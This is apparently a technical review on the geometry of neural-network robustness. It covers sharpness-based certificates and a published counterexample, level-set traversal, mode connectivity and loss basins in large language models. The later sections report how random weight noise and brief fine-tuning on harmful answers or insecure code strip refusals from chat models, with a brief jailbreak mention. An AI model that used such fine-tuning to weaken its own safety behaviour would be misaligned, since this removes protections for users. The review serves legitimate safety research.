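Later studies have found robust networks whose loss is not especially flat. Cao, Yuan and Sayed (2025), in *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms*, compared training one shared model with decentralised training, in which each machine trains its own copy and exchanges weights only with its neighbours. With large batches, the decentralised methods were more accurate under AutoAttack. When training used strong attacks, they were more accurate even in cases where their models were sharper.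 Cao and colleagues attribute this partly to the shared model reducing its training loss less, and conclude that robustness does not depend on flatness alone.

Yu and colleagues found a pattern that fits the older view better. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with smooth activation functions in place of ReLU, and varied the maximum second derivative of these functions from 1 to 50. Accuracy under attack was highest when this value was between 4 and 10, and their Hessian measure was lowest in the same range. However, they ran each setting only once, and changing the activation function also changes what the network can compute, so lower curvature may accompany the gain in robustness without causing it.

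### Flat regions where the network is confidently wrong

Walter and colleagues derived a formula that helps to explain why flatness and robustness can come apart. For a network's last layer and the usual cross-entropy loss, the relative sharpness at one input is

κ = ‖W‖² × ‖h‖² × Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where W is the layer's weights, h is the features it receives and pⱼ is the probability it gives to class j. The sum is close to zero whenever the network is nearly certain of some class. The correct label does not appear in the formula, so a confident mistake can look as flat as a confident right answer.

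The first section's five-step attack on the linear classifier changes p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. This quantity starts at 0.0003, rises to 0.235 after the third step, just before the label changes, and falls to 0.011 after the fifth, even though the loss keeps rising.

Walter and colleagues found the same pattern in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They measured relative sharpness during a ten-step PGD attack with a limit of 8/255 per pixel. Sharpness rose to a peak and then dropped almost to zero while the loss stayed high. They place the peak at the decision boundary, where the network is least certain, and call the flat region beyond it the uncanny valley, a term they had already used as the title of a 2024 paper.

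"Flat" here means that the loss has low curvature, but it can still have a steep slope. After the fifth step in the linear example, the loss still rises by 0.99 for each unit that the score falls, which is almost the fastest possible rate. Low curvature therefore doesn't imply the nearly vanishing gradients that Walter and colleagues describe in these regions. For cross-entropy with the correct label, the gradient with respect to the logits is near its maximum when the network is confidently wrong.

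They also changed the flatness of trained networks directly by multiplying the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50, then tracked the loss during a weak attack of 25 steps of size 0.001. In their example, the loss rose steadily from the first step at a factor of 0.5. At a factor of 50, it stayed almost constant until a particular step and then rose abruptly. Inputs where the network was flatter to begin with generally kept a low loss for more steps.

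This experiment shows that flatness controls how the loss changes near an input, but the scaling cannot make the labels more robust. If the layer has no bias, the scaling changes no labels or boundaries, like the scaling that masked the linear classifier's gradients in the section on iterative attacks. Doubling that classifier's weights and bias reduces its relative sharpness at (3, 1) by a factor of about 745 without moving the boundary. A tolerance based on the loss therefore allows more steps after the scaling, but one based on the label allows the same number as before.

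### A certificate based on flatness

Walter and colleagues also tried to turn relative sharpness into a certified radius. An input change of size t moves the features by at most Lt, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the layers that produce them. If the features have length at least q, a change to the last layer's weights of at most Lt/q times their own length can have the same effect on the output. Expanding the loss in powers of that weight change gives a gradient term, a curvature term that contains κ, and a remainder.

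For a model at a minimum of the loss, they drop the gradient term. With k classes and m features, this leaves

rise in loss ≤ t²L²κ/(2q²) + t³kmL⁶/(24q³).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerance and solving for t would give a radius within which the loss can't rise by more than that tolerance. The radius grows as κ falls, up to a limit set by the second term. Walter and colleagues present the bound as valid but say it is not meant to be tight in practice.

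Opazo (September 2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, showed that the loss gradient for an individual example need not be zero at a minimum of the training loss. Training minimises the average loss, so the average gradient is zero at the minimum, but the gradients for individual examples may be nonzero and cancel one another. With cross-entropy and nonzero features, the loss on one example has no minimum at finite weights, because making the right answer more confident always lowers that loss further.

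His counterexample has one feature, equal to the input, and three training examples with the input 1. Two belong to class 1 and one to class 0. The average loss is lowest when class 1 has probability 2/3, for instance with weights of 0 for class 0 and log 2 ≈ 0.693 for class 1. At that point the gradients from the two class 1 examples cancel the gradient from the class 0 example.

Moving the input of a class 1 example from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232, while the published formula allows a rise of only 0.000011, less than 1/210 of the actual rise. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the formula certifies a radius of 0.0299. The input change of 0.01 is well inside that radius, yet the loss rises by 23 times the tolerance. This refutes the guarantee about the loss, although the label does not change because the boundary is at an input of 0.

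The error matters most for small steps. The missing term is proportional to t and the curvature term to t², so making the input change ten times smaller makes the missing term ten times larger relative to the curvature term. With a change of 0.001 in the same example, the actual rise is more than 2,000 times what the formula allows.

### The softmax shift

Opazo's other objection is that κ can change when the predictions don't. A classifier turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class therefore changes ‖W‖², and with it κ, without changing the predictions. In the counterexample, class weights of 10 and 10.693 give the same probabilities as 0 and 0.693 but make κ about 446 times as large.

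The certificate is still valid, because a bound that is too large is still a bound, but two copies of the same classifier would receive different radii. Subtracting the average class weights from the weights of every class removes the ambiguity and gives the smallest κ that any shift can produce. A common convention instead sets the weights of one class to zero. Averaged over the choice of class, this gives a κ twice as large as the smallest value.

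The effect may be small in ordinary networks. The five CIFAR-10 networks that Opazo trained started with values of κ only 10% to 12% above the minimum. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, moved these values closer to the minimum during training.

The shift causes more trouble when κ is part of the training objective. Opazo took 45 trained classifiers, made a shifted copy of each in which κ was 100 times as large, and gave both versions the same training update. Before the update, the two versions' predictions were identical to within rounding, but afterwards they differed in every pair. In the five CIFAR-10 networks that he updated in full, the largest difference in a predicted probability was at least 0.99. With the centred version of κ, the predictions in each pair still matched after the update. Opazo deliberately made the shift large, so these results show that the problem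 can occur but don't indicate how often it does.

### The repaired radius and its test on CIFAR-10

Opazo's repair keeps the gradient term. Let g be the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and D the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. A feature change of size d then raises the loss by at most

gd + D²d²/8.

The second term holds for any feature change, however large, because the curvature of the loss in feature space never exceeds D²/4. For a tolerance ε, the certified radius is

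2ε / (g + √(g² + D²ε/2)).

In the counterexample, g = 0.231 and D = 0.693, so a tolerance of 0.0001 gives a radius of 0.00043. This is about 1/69 of the published radius and very close to the point where the loss actually exceeds the tolerance. A softmax shift changes neither g nor D. Dividing this radius by a proven upper bound on L gives a radius for input changes.

To test whether the missing term matters in trained networks, Opazo moved the features of 2,048 test images in the direction that raised the loss fastest, in each of the five CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the size of the move as a fraction of the feature vector's length. The last two columns are medians over the 10,240 network-image pairs.

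| Size of move | Loss rose by more than the curvature term | Gradient term ÷ curvature term | Repaired bound ÷ actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100% | 1,060 | 1.04 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 106 | 1.39 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| 1% | 98.3% | 1.06 | 38 |

The repaired bound held in every case, but it became very loose for larger moves. A radius based on the curvature term alone, with a tolerance of 0.1, failed for 24.4% of the pairs. This rate does not apply to the full published formula, which also contains a cubic term. Opazo moved the features directly, so the test does not show that a small change to an image could produce the same movement.

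As of early October 2026, Walter and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Their experiments and the formula that links relative sharpness to confidence do not depend on the faulty step. Opazo's objection also does not apply to their original expansion, which kept the gradient term. It does refute the claim that low relative sharpness alone guarantees a radius in which the loss stays low, because the gradient must also be small. At a confident right answer, both the curvature and the gradient are small, so the loss is locally stable. At a confident wrong answer, the curvature is just as small but the gradient is large.

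Label robustness can be measured without using flatness. The last layer is linear, so the ratio that DeepFool uses gives the exact distance to the boundary in feature space, which is 0.693/0.693 = 1 in Opazo's counterexample. The hard part of certifying a deep network is bounding how far an input change can move the features, and the curvature of the last layer gives no information about that.

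## Long paths of small changes that leave the output the same

The distance to the boundary, r, depends only on the most harmful direction. Small changes that avoid this direction can add up to far more than r without changing the output. In the first section, for example, the input to the linear classifier moved a million steps parallel to the boundary. Researchers have found long paths of this kind in deep networks too, both between pictures of unrelated objects and between the weights of separately trained networks.

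### Level sets

*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) studies sets of inputs for which an image classifier has the same confidence. The level set of a class at confidence p contains every input for which the network gives that class probability exactly p. The superlevel set contains every input for which the probability is at least p.

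A level set of a smooth function is regular if the gradient is nonzero everywhere on it. In a space of d dimensions, a regular level set has d − 1 dimensions. This is because the function changes with at least one coordinate at each point on the set, so we can change the other d − 1 coordinates slightly and adjust that one to restore the function's value. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 coordinates, this leaves 150,527 dimensions in which to move.

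A small step at right angles to the gradient stays close to the level set, but the errors add up if the set is curved. Suppose a function's value is the distance from the origin in the plane, so its level sets are circles. Starting at a distance of 5, a step of 0.5 at right angles to the gradient raises the value only to 5.025. After 100 such steps, the value is √(25 + 100 × 0.25) ≈ 7.07. If a small correction along the gradient follows each step, the point can go round the circle forever, but it never gets more than 10 away from its starting point. A level set with d − 1 dimensions allows endless movement but doesn't guarantee a large distance. Only experiments can show how far the level sets of a real network extend.

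### Level Set Traversal

Balasubramanian and colleagues explore level sets with an algorithm called Level Set Traversal. It starts from a source image x with label y and moves it towards a target image of another class. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the difference Δ between the target and x.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss for label y at x.
3. Find the part of Δ that lies along g, which is cg with c = (g·Δ)/‖g‖².
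4. Subtract this part and move x by a small fraction η of what remains, η(Δ − cg).
5. Move each pixel by at most ε against the gradient, which lowers the loss and restores lost confidence.
6. Stop if the confidence in y has fallen by more than δ since the start. Otherwise, repeat from the new image.

Step 5 is an ordinary attack step in reverse. For ImageNet, the algorithm ran for 400 iterations with η = 0.01, ε = 0.002 (half a grey level) and δ = 0.2. If each iteration closes 1% of the remaining gap, about 90% of the original gap is left after ten iterations and about 2% after 400. Balasubramanian and colleagues confirm that the image still looks different from the target after ten iterations.

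Suppose a linear classifier has score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the source is (3, 1), with score 8, and the target is (0, 0), with score −5. The difference from source to target is (−3, −1). Removing its component along the gradient, (−1.56, −2.08), leaves (−1.44, 1.08), so the path heads toward (1.56, 2.08), where the score is still 8. This is the closest point to the target with that score. Its distance from the target is 2.6, which is the difference between the two scores, 13, divided by the length of the gradient, 5.

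When the slope is steep, the input only has to move a small distance to reach a different output. A network that is very sensitive in one direction can therefore have a level set for "goose" that passes very close to pictures of dogs.

### From a goose to a terrier

Balasubramanian and colleagues ran the algorithm on a normally trained ResNet-50, starting from a picture of a goose and moving towards one of a Scottish terrier. The network labelled every image on the path a goose with very high confidence, including the last, which looks like a terrier to people. If the two pictures differ by about 0.3 per pixel value, they are 0.3 × 388 ≈ 116 apart in Euclidean distance, whereas the certified radii for ImageNet in the second section were at most 2.

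They then paired each of about 1,000 source images with five targets. For the normally trained ResNet-50, the final images typically differed from their targets by about two grey levels per pixel.

An ordinary targeted attack can also make a network label a dog as a goose, but the confidence in "goose" typically drops almost to zero along the straight line from a real goose to the attacked dog, whereas it stays close to 1 on the line from the goose to the final image of Level Set Traversal. Someone who knows that final image can therefore take equal steps straight towards it without recomputing the gradient. The confidence falls rapidly even slightly beyond the final image.

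Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the superlevel sets as star-like because such lines run from one source towards images of many other classes. They also measured confidence over triangles whose corners are the source and two final images. The table gives averages for two kinds of network. The adversarially trained versions were trained against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel.

| Network | Confidence at source | Confidence along lines | Confidence over triangles | Share of triangle within 0.2 of source confidence |
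|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 53% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 85% |
| DeiT-S, normal | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 71% |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 63% |

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 keeps its label over much more of each triangle than the normally trained one, even far outside the radius used in training. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes insensitivity worse. The results for DeiT-S, a vision transformer, support this conclusion much less clearly.

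The algorithm also ended farther from its targets on adversarially trained networks. The typical difference per pixel value was 0.029 for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, compared with 0.008 for the normally trained version, and the final images for DeiT-S contained visible traces of the source. The corners of these triangles therefore look a little more like the source, which may explain part of the higher confidence.

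### When an unchanged output is wrong

An unchanged output is a sign of robustness only if the right answer also stays the same. A network that keeps its answer after the right answer has changed is excessively invariant. The opposite fault is adversarial vulnerability, in which the network changes its answer even though the right answer is the same.

Excessive invariance can occur even inside a certified radius. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues altered handwritten digits by up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). To find the alterations, they started from the most similar training image of another class and aligned it with the original digit. They tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. According to Balasubramanian and colleagues, the network's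 agreement with people fell to 60%.

The certificate correctly guaranteed that the output would stay the same, but that output was wrong for a digit that people now read differently. A radius of 0.4 is unusually large, and at 0.5 an attacker could turn every digit into the same uniform grey. Bartoldson and colleagues also found attacked images that no longer clearly showed their original class at the much smaller radius of 8/255. A count of the steps a network tolerates should therefore stop where the right answer changes.

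Making a model less sensitive to attacks can also make it less responsive to changes that should matter. Balasubramanian and colleagues illustrate this with a model that multiplies its input by an invertible matrix. Every change to the input changes the output, but some changes have very little effect. The matrix's condition number is the ratio between its largest and smallest stretching factors. If it is 1,000, it takes 1,000 steps in the weakest direction to change the output as much as one step of the same size in the strongest. Shrinking the whole matrix reduces the effect of attacks, but it also reduces the model's response in the directions where it was already weak.

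### What stays the same when weights change

Weight changes can also leave the output the same, in three different senses.

| What stays the same | Example | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| The output for every possible input | Rotating a layer's weights and inputs together, or rescaling two ReLU layers | The tolerance to later weight changes |
| The outputs on a chosen set of inputs, at least approximately | Functionally invariant paths | Outputs on other inputs |
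| The average loss | Mode connectivity | Individual outputs, even on the inputs tested |

The linear classifier shows how much the choice of inputs matters. The inputs (3, 1) and (1, 1) both have a second coordinate of 1, so raising w₂ and lowering b by the same amount leaves their scores unchanged, however many times this is repeated. But the score of (2, 0) starts at 1 and falls by 0.35 with every step of size 0.5, so its label changes at the third step. A test on only the first two inputs would suggest that the classifier can tolerate any number of these steps.

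For deep networks, Raghavan, Li and Thomson (2020), in *Geometric algorithms for predicting resilience and recovering damage in neural networks*, measure a weight change by its effect on the outputs. If J is the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, a small weight change e changes the outputs by a squared distance of about

eᵀge, where g = JᵀJ.

The matrix g is averaged over many inputs, so each eigenvalue gives the average squared change in output for a step of size 1 along its eigenvector. Unlike the Hessian of the loss, g measures changes in the outputs, so computing it doesn't require labels.

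Some eigenvalues must be zero if the network has more weights than outputs to preserve. For example, 60,000 training images with ten outputs each give 600,000 outputs to preserve. A network with 1.4 million weights has at least 800,000 perpendicular directions in which a small step leaves all of these outputs unchanged to first order.

Raghavan and colleagues call a direction vulnerable if its eigenvalue is above 0.001. In VGG-11, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, fewer than one in 10,000 directions were vulnerable. The network's accuracy was 91% before any change and between 88% and 91% after random weight changes of size 1. A change of the same size along vulnerable directions reduced its accuracy to 13%, and it labelled most images as automobiles.

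### Functionally invariant paths

Raghavan and Thomson (2022), in *Engineering flexible machine learning systems by traversing functionally-invariant paths*, use the same measure to move a network a long way through weight space. Each step e has a fixed length and minimises

eᵀge + β(e·∇L).

The first term keeps the outputs on the chosen inputs nearly the same. The second, weighted by β, lowers another loss, L. Because g changes as the weights move, the algorithm has to find a new direction at every step. If L is zero, the weights move in whichever direction changes the outputs least.

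One experiment began with a network of 1.4 million weights that recognised handwritten digits with about 98% accuracy. The second loss was computed on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. By the end of the path, the network recognised clothing with 89% accuracy and digits with 96%. Ordinary retraining on clothing, by contrast, quickly destroyed its ability to recognise digits.

In a longer experiment, a ResNet-18 learned twenty groups of five classes from CIFAR-100, one group after another. The algorithm used a small sample of inputs from the previous groups to preserve the network's earlier abilities. The network's final accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 26.9% for ordinary retraining.

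The second loss can also pull weights towards zero. Raghavan and Thomson moved a digit classifier to a point where 99.1% of its weights were zero and its accuracy was still 96.3% to 96.8%. Randomly chosen networks with the same share of zeros scored 6% to 10%. A network can therefore lose nearly all its weights and keep most of its accuracy if the remaining weights adjust along the way.

These paths do not preserve the whole function. Raghavan and Thomson sampled ten networks along a path with no second loss and averaged their outputs. The averaged output was correct for 55.6% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, compared with 37% for the original network. Averaging would have made no difference if all ten networks had computed the same function. The gain doesn't show that the averaged networks resist worst-case changes, because the attacker computed the perturbations on a separate network.

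### Curved paths between separately trained networks

Two networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, usually end up far apart in weight space. A continuous path of low loss can often connect them, a finding called mode connectivity. Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. both reported such paths in 2018.

The output often changes along a straight line between the two networks, even when they compute the same function. The small network in the second section has the output ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1. Swapping its two hidden units changes the weights but not the function. Halfway between the two versions, both units compute ReLU(x₁), so the output becomes 2ReLU(x₁) − 1. The input (0, 1.5) has a score of 0.5 at both ends of the line and −1 in the middle.

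In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025) find curved paths with a method that resembles Level Set Traversal. They move a few layers slightly towards the destination network, train for a few steps to bring the loss back down, and repeat, adding the other layers in stages. They also rescale the weights after each move, because averaging unrelated weights shrinks them. For example, the midpoint between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 71% as long as either.

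For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Tian and colleagues kept the training loss below 0.04 along the whole path, and below 0.006 after further tuning. An untrained network has a loss of about 2.3. The endpoints' weight vectors were almost perpendicular in every layer, so the distance between the two networks was about 1.4 times the length of either weight vector. By their count, finding a path took 3,584 to 35,840 passes through the training data, compared with 30 to train an endpoint.

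A loss this close to zero also limits how many images the network can misclassify. If the network chooses a wrong class, the right class has a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that image is at least 0.693. An average loss of 0.006 therefore means that the network misclassifies at most 0.9% of the training images. This limit doesn't apply to new images, and the test loss of the ResNet-18 networks rose along the path.

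Tian and colleagues also dispute some of the earlier evidence. The training script that Garipov and co-authors released uses the same random seed by default, so two runs start from identical weights and finish close together. When Tian and colleagues used different seeds, the older method's path reached a training loss above 1.15. So the method can fail, but the default setting alone doesn't prove that the original experiments used matching seeds.

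Tian and colleagues suggest that all networks trained in the usual way may lie in one connected region of low loss. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) makes the same conjecture for a small model that adds numbers modulo 97. In ten repetitions of the path-finding method, accuracy stayed above 99.85%. This supports the conjecture, but no number of successful pairs can prove it for every pair of networks.

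### Straight paths between large models

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) explains that the loss usually stays low along a straight line between two networks only if they shared the early part of their training or one has been rearranged to match the other. Greater width can also help. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), merging networks along a straight line gave steadily better results as the networks got wider, and the merged networks eventually matched the originals without any rearrangement. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes one explanation, in which the directions that each wide network uses have no effect on the other, so averaging the two networks works like combining their outputs.

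Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, transform language models with up to 7 billion weights. Transformers, the usual design for such models, allow many weight changes that leave the function exactly the same. For instance, each attention head multiplies its "query" weights by its "key" weights, so multiplying one by a matrix and the other by the matching inverse does not affect the output. Li and Shen choose these transformations to lower the loss of the models between the two endpoints.

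They measure success by the loss barrier, which is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss of its endpoints. The table gives their results on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for pairs of open models from the Pythia and OLMo families. The last three columns give perplexities after alignment.

| Model pair | Barrier before | Barrier after | Endpoints | Lowest in between | Highest in between |
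|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 | 71.3 and 64.7 | 45.4 | 82.5 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 | 17.7 and 17.6 | 13.0 | 22.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 | 13.2 and 13.0 | 9.7 | 15.7 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 | 10.8 and 11.6 | 9.8 | 51.8 |

An earlier method, from *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), transforms only one of the two models. In Li and Shen's tests, it left a barrier of 0.42 for Pythia-1B. They prove that transforming both models adds no new paths, so their method does better because the search is easier.

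The loss varies more along the aligned paths than the small barriers suggest. For Pythia-6.9B, perplexity falls from 13.2 to 9.7 near one end, then climbs to 15.7 in the middle. The loss therefore rises by ln(15.7/9.7) ≈ 0.48 from its lowest point to its highest, more than twice the reported barrier. Li and Shen optimised the transformations on WikiText text, which probably adapted the models between the endpoints to that kind of text. The transformations can't change the endpoints themselves.

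The straight line also connects the transformed copies, not the original weights. Weights can be rotated gradually without changing the output, but swapping two attention heads is a jump. A small barrier along that line therefore doesn't show that a sequence of small, harmless changes connects the original models.

Models can have a similar loss on one kind of text but different abilities. The original Pythia-1B scored 83.9% on the science test SciQ and 56.7% on ARC-Easy. The merged model scored 64.4% and 37.2%, although the barrier on WikiText was only 0.23. Li and Shen suggest that learning the alignment from more text might preserve more of these abilities.

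## Basins in the weight space of large language models

The paths in the previous section follow chosen directions away from a trained model. The weights of a large language model can move some distance in most directions while its measured performance stays nearly the same. The region where this holds is called a basin. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, measured how far such basins extend and found that the distance varies greatly with direction.

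### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

Chen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model with 8 billion weights, all trained to follow instructions. They used four benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K for mathematics, HumanEval for programming and AdvBench for safety. AdvBench consists of harmful requests that a model should refuse. Each answer scores 1 if it is correct or safe and 0 otherwise, and the benchmark score is the average.

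The experiments moved the trained weights θ to θ + αδ and measured the score as α grew. The direction δ was chosen in three ways.

- For a random direction, they drew every coordinate of δ from a standard normal distribution. α is then the standard deviation of the noise added to each weight.
- For a worst-case direction, they searched with gradient steps for the δ that did most damage.
- For a fine-tuning direction, they subtracted the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it.

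δ has the same length in all three cases, about √d for a model with d weights, so a given α always corresponds to the same distance. For Qwen2.5-7B, √d is about 84,000, and noise of only 0.003 per weight moves the model a distance of 251.

In random directions, the scores stayed almost constant at first and then collapsed, and different random directions gave nearly identical curves. In the worst-case directions, every score on every model had already collapsed at the smallest distance tested. The table shows the programming score of Qwen2.5-7B in one random direction.

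| Noise per weight | Distance moved | Programming score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 84 | 0.89 |
| 0.002 | 167 | 0.86 |
| 0.003 | 251 | 0.80 |
| 0.004 | 335 | 0.74 |
| 0.005 | 418 | 0.45 |
| 0.006 | 502 | 0 |

The safety score stayed at 1 up to noise of 0.001, and the mathematics and knowledge scores stayed at 0.84 and 0.76 up to 0.0015. Chen and colleagues say that scores inside a basin are literally unchanged, but they give the basin's size as 0.003, where the programming score had fallen by eight points.

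Moving a distance of 251 takes 251 steps of size 1 along a single random direction, but about 63,000 if each step has a new random direction, because random steps partly cancel.

### How many directions are safe

A few random directions might not be typical, so Chen and colleagues ran a statistical test on Qwen2.5-7B with AdvBench. They applied the Clopper–Pearson bound (see the section on certified radii) to 100,000 samples. They report with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions keep the full safety score at noise of 0.01, and over 65% do at 0.02. Up to a tenth of random directions could therefore still lower the score at 0.01, and the test does not cover directions that someone has deliberately chosen.

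These noise levels are hard to reconcile with the other results. The programming score reaches zero by 0.006, and the paper reports a constant safety score only up to 0.001. It describes the test as using noise up to 0.003. It also gives the noise at which the average safety score stays above 0.9 as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another. All these figures would agree if the larger ones were ten times too high, in which case the 90% result would apply at noise of 0.001.

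### Why task scores have a flat floor

Chen and colleagues plot the scores upside down, so the region of good performance looks like a basin with a flat floor. The floor appears when the benchmark counts correct answers, but when it uses the probability the model assigns to the correct text, performance changes smoothly from the start.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the right answer's logit is higher by 2. The right answer then has probability 0.88 and loss 0.13. If noise in the weights narrows the gap to 1, the probability falls to 0.73 and the loss more than doubles to 0.31, but the answer stays the same. The answer changes only when the gap closes, and the score for that question then drops from 1 to 0.

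This threshold can explain a basin's flat floor and steep edge only if it falls within a narrow range for most questions. If the noise needed to change an answer varied widely between questions, the average score would decline gradually as noise increased.

The model's wording can also change well before its score does. Chen and colleagues asked noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B for a strategy to hack into a government database. They used greedy decoding, so any difference came from the weights. The copies phrased their refusals differently, and one offered advice on cybersecurity instead, but all of them refused. Similarly, Du and colleagues found that changing the number format altered the text of programs but seldom their test results.

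### Larger models, larger basins

Across six Qwen2.5 models, the basins grew with model size. The smallest model, with half a billion weights, had no clear flat floor. The 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as large as the 7-billion-weight model's. If basin size here means noise per weight, the total distance is about four times as large, because the square root of the number of weights also roughly doubles.

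Three vision-language models also had basins. Their ability to read text in pictures tolerated more noise than their chart interpretation, harder reasoning or safety. Chen and colleagues suggest that easier tasks have wider basins because training reaches flat regions for them sooner.

They also conclude that larger models should be more robust to fine-tuning and to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's refusals). Basin growth in random directions is weak evidence for this, since harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks don't follow random directions.

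### Where fine-tuning goes

Fine-tuning directions fell between the random and worst-case ones. Moving Qwen2.5-7B towards Qwen2.5-7B-1M, a version its developers had trained further, gave curves much like those for random noise. The basins were narrower and had steeper edges in the direction of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. Ten steps of training on harmful answers gave a direction in which the safety score collapsed quickly while the other three scores remained intact.

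Chen and colleagues found a similar split with data from Betley and co-authors, who had shown that training a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. The safety basin was much narrower in the insecure-code direction than in the secure-code direction, while the MMLU basin was about equally wide in both.

The actual distances that fine-tuning moved the weights varied widely.

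| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on harmful AdvBench answers | 0.071 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on Alpaca at a low learning rate | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on Alpaca at a higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 152 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B to a version that DeepSeek trained | 359 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,821 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that common fine-tuning stays within the basin, whose radius is 251, but the DeepSeek version moved further than that. Comparing the shorter distances with 251 is also misleading, because 251 is the radius in random directions. If the AdvBench run in the table removed the model's refusals, as the curves for such training suggest, the safety basin extends less than 1/3,500 as far in that direction as in random directions.

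They also argue that benign fine-tuning can do no more damage than random noise, since fine-tuning is meant to improve the model. Their results for a small GPT-2 model contradict this if the noise and the fine-tuning move the weights equally far. Noise of 0.005 per weight raised the model's loss on the original kind of text from 3.05 to 3.07. Fine-tuning on C4, a collection of web text, raised it to 3.51 while moving the weights only a hundredth as far.

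Training with noise made the model more tolerant. The GO optimiser adds fresh noise of 0.01 to every weight before computing each gradient. Before any noise was added to the trained weights, GO's loss was slightly higher than ordinary training's (3.11 against 3.05), but under noise of 0.035 it rose only to 3.52, against 7.41. At the longest fine-tuning distance on C4, the loss was 6.69 with GO and 8.53 with ordinary training. SAM, which trains against worst-case weight changes, tolerated strong noise less well than GO when its radius was large, but did slightly better at the shorter C4 distances. Tolerance to noise therefore doesn't fully predict tolerance to fine-tuning.

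### Earlier measurements of safety basins

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier finding of basins in how reliably models refuse harmful requests. The researchers tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They scaled the random change in each layer to the length of that layer's weight vector, so a change of 0.25 moves each layer's weights by a quarter of that length. If a typical weight is around 0.02, the later study's noise of 0.003 corresponds to about 0.15 on this scale.

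Near the original weights, the models refused almost all of 80 AdvBench requests. Beyond some distance, they abruptly stopped refusing. By contrast, Llama-2-7B-chat's scores on three MMLU subjects changed gradually and sometimes rose slightly at first. Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of a flat floor in those scores to the use of likelihoods.

Peng and colleagues detected refusals by keywords, so nonsense could count as a failure to refuse. Llama-2 produced nonsense at 0.5 in either direction along one line. But at −0.25 it fluently solved an arithmetic problem and began a guide to spreading computer viruses, so it had lost its refusals but kept its other abilities. At +0.25 it still refused but called the arithmetic problem unclear, so the basin was not symmetric along that line.

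The system prompt, which gives general instructions before the user's request, also affects the basin. Peng and colleagues measured the share of harmful requests that a model did not comply with, averaged over weight changes of up to 0.5. Removing the default system prompt from an early Mistral model lowered this average from 74% to 21%. In a separate comparison, Llama-2-13B-chat had a wider basin than the 7-billion-weight version.

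The average has been proposed as a way to predict the risk from fine-tuning. Llama-2 scored 85 and Vicuna, another chat model, scored 73. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama-2 failed to refuse 85.2% of 520 requests and Vicuna failed to refuse 89.2%. The higher-scoring model failed less often, as predicted, but the evidence is weak because only two models were compared and their failure rates were similar.

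Some slight changes to a model's weights made jailbreak prompts much less effective, although the test on Llama-2 used only six prompts, four of which worked on the original model.

### A bound from averaging over weight noise

Measurements in random directions cannot guarantee anything about fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues obtain a guarantee by applying randomized smoothing to weights instead of inputs. Let S(θ) be a model's benchmark score, and let s(θ) be the average score over noisy copies of it:

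s(θ) = average of S(θ + ε), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

If fine-tuning moves the weights from θ to θ′, then

s(θ′) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(s(θ)) − ‖θ′ − θ‖/σ ).

This is the formula for noisy inputs with the weights replacing the inputs, and the same proof applies. It holds for perturbations in every direction, including the worst, and for any number of steps that end at θ′.

The theorem assumes nothing about the network, but the score must lie between 0 and 1, the benchmark must stay the same, and the noise must be Gaussian with the same σ before and after fine-tuning. The noise must also be independent of the fine-tuning, so the theorem doesn't cover someone who sees a particular noisy copy and fine-tunes it to exploit that noise. As with noisy inputs, s(θ) must be estimated by sampling.

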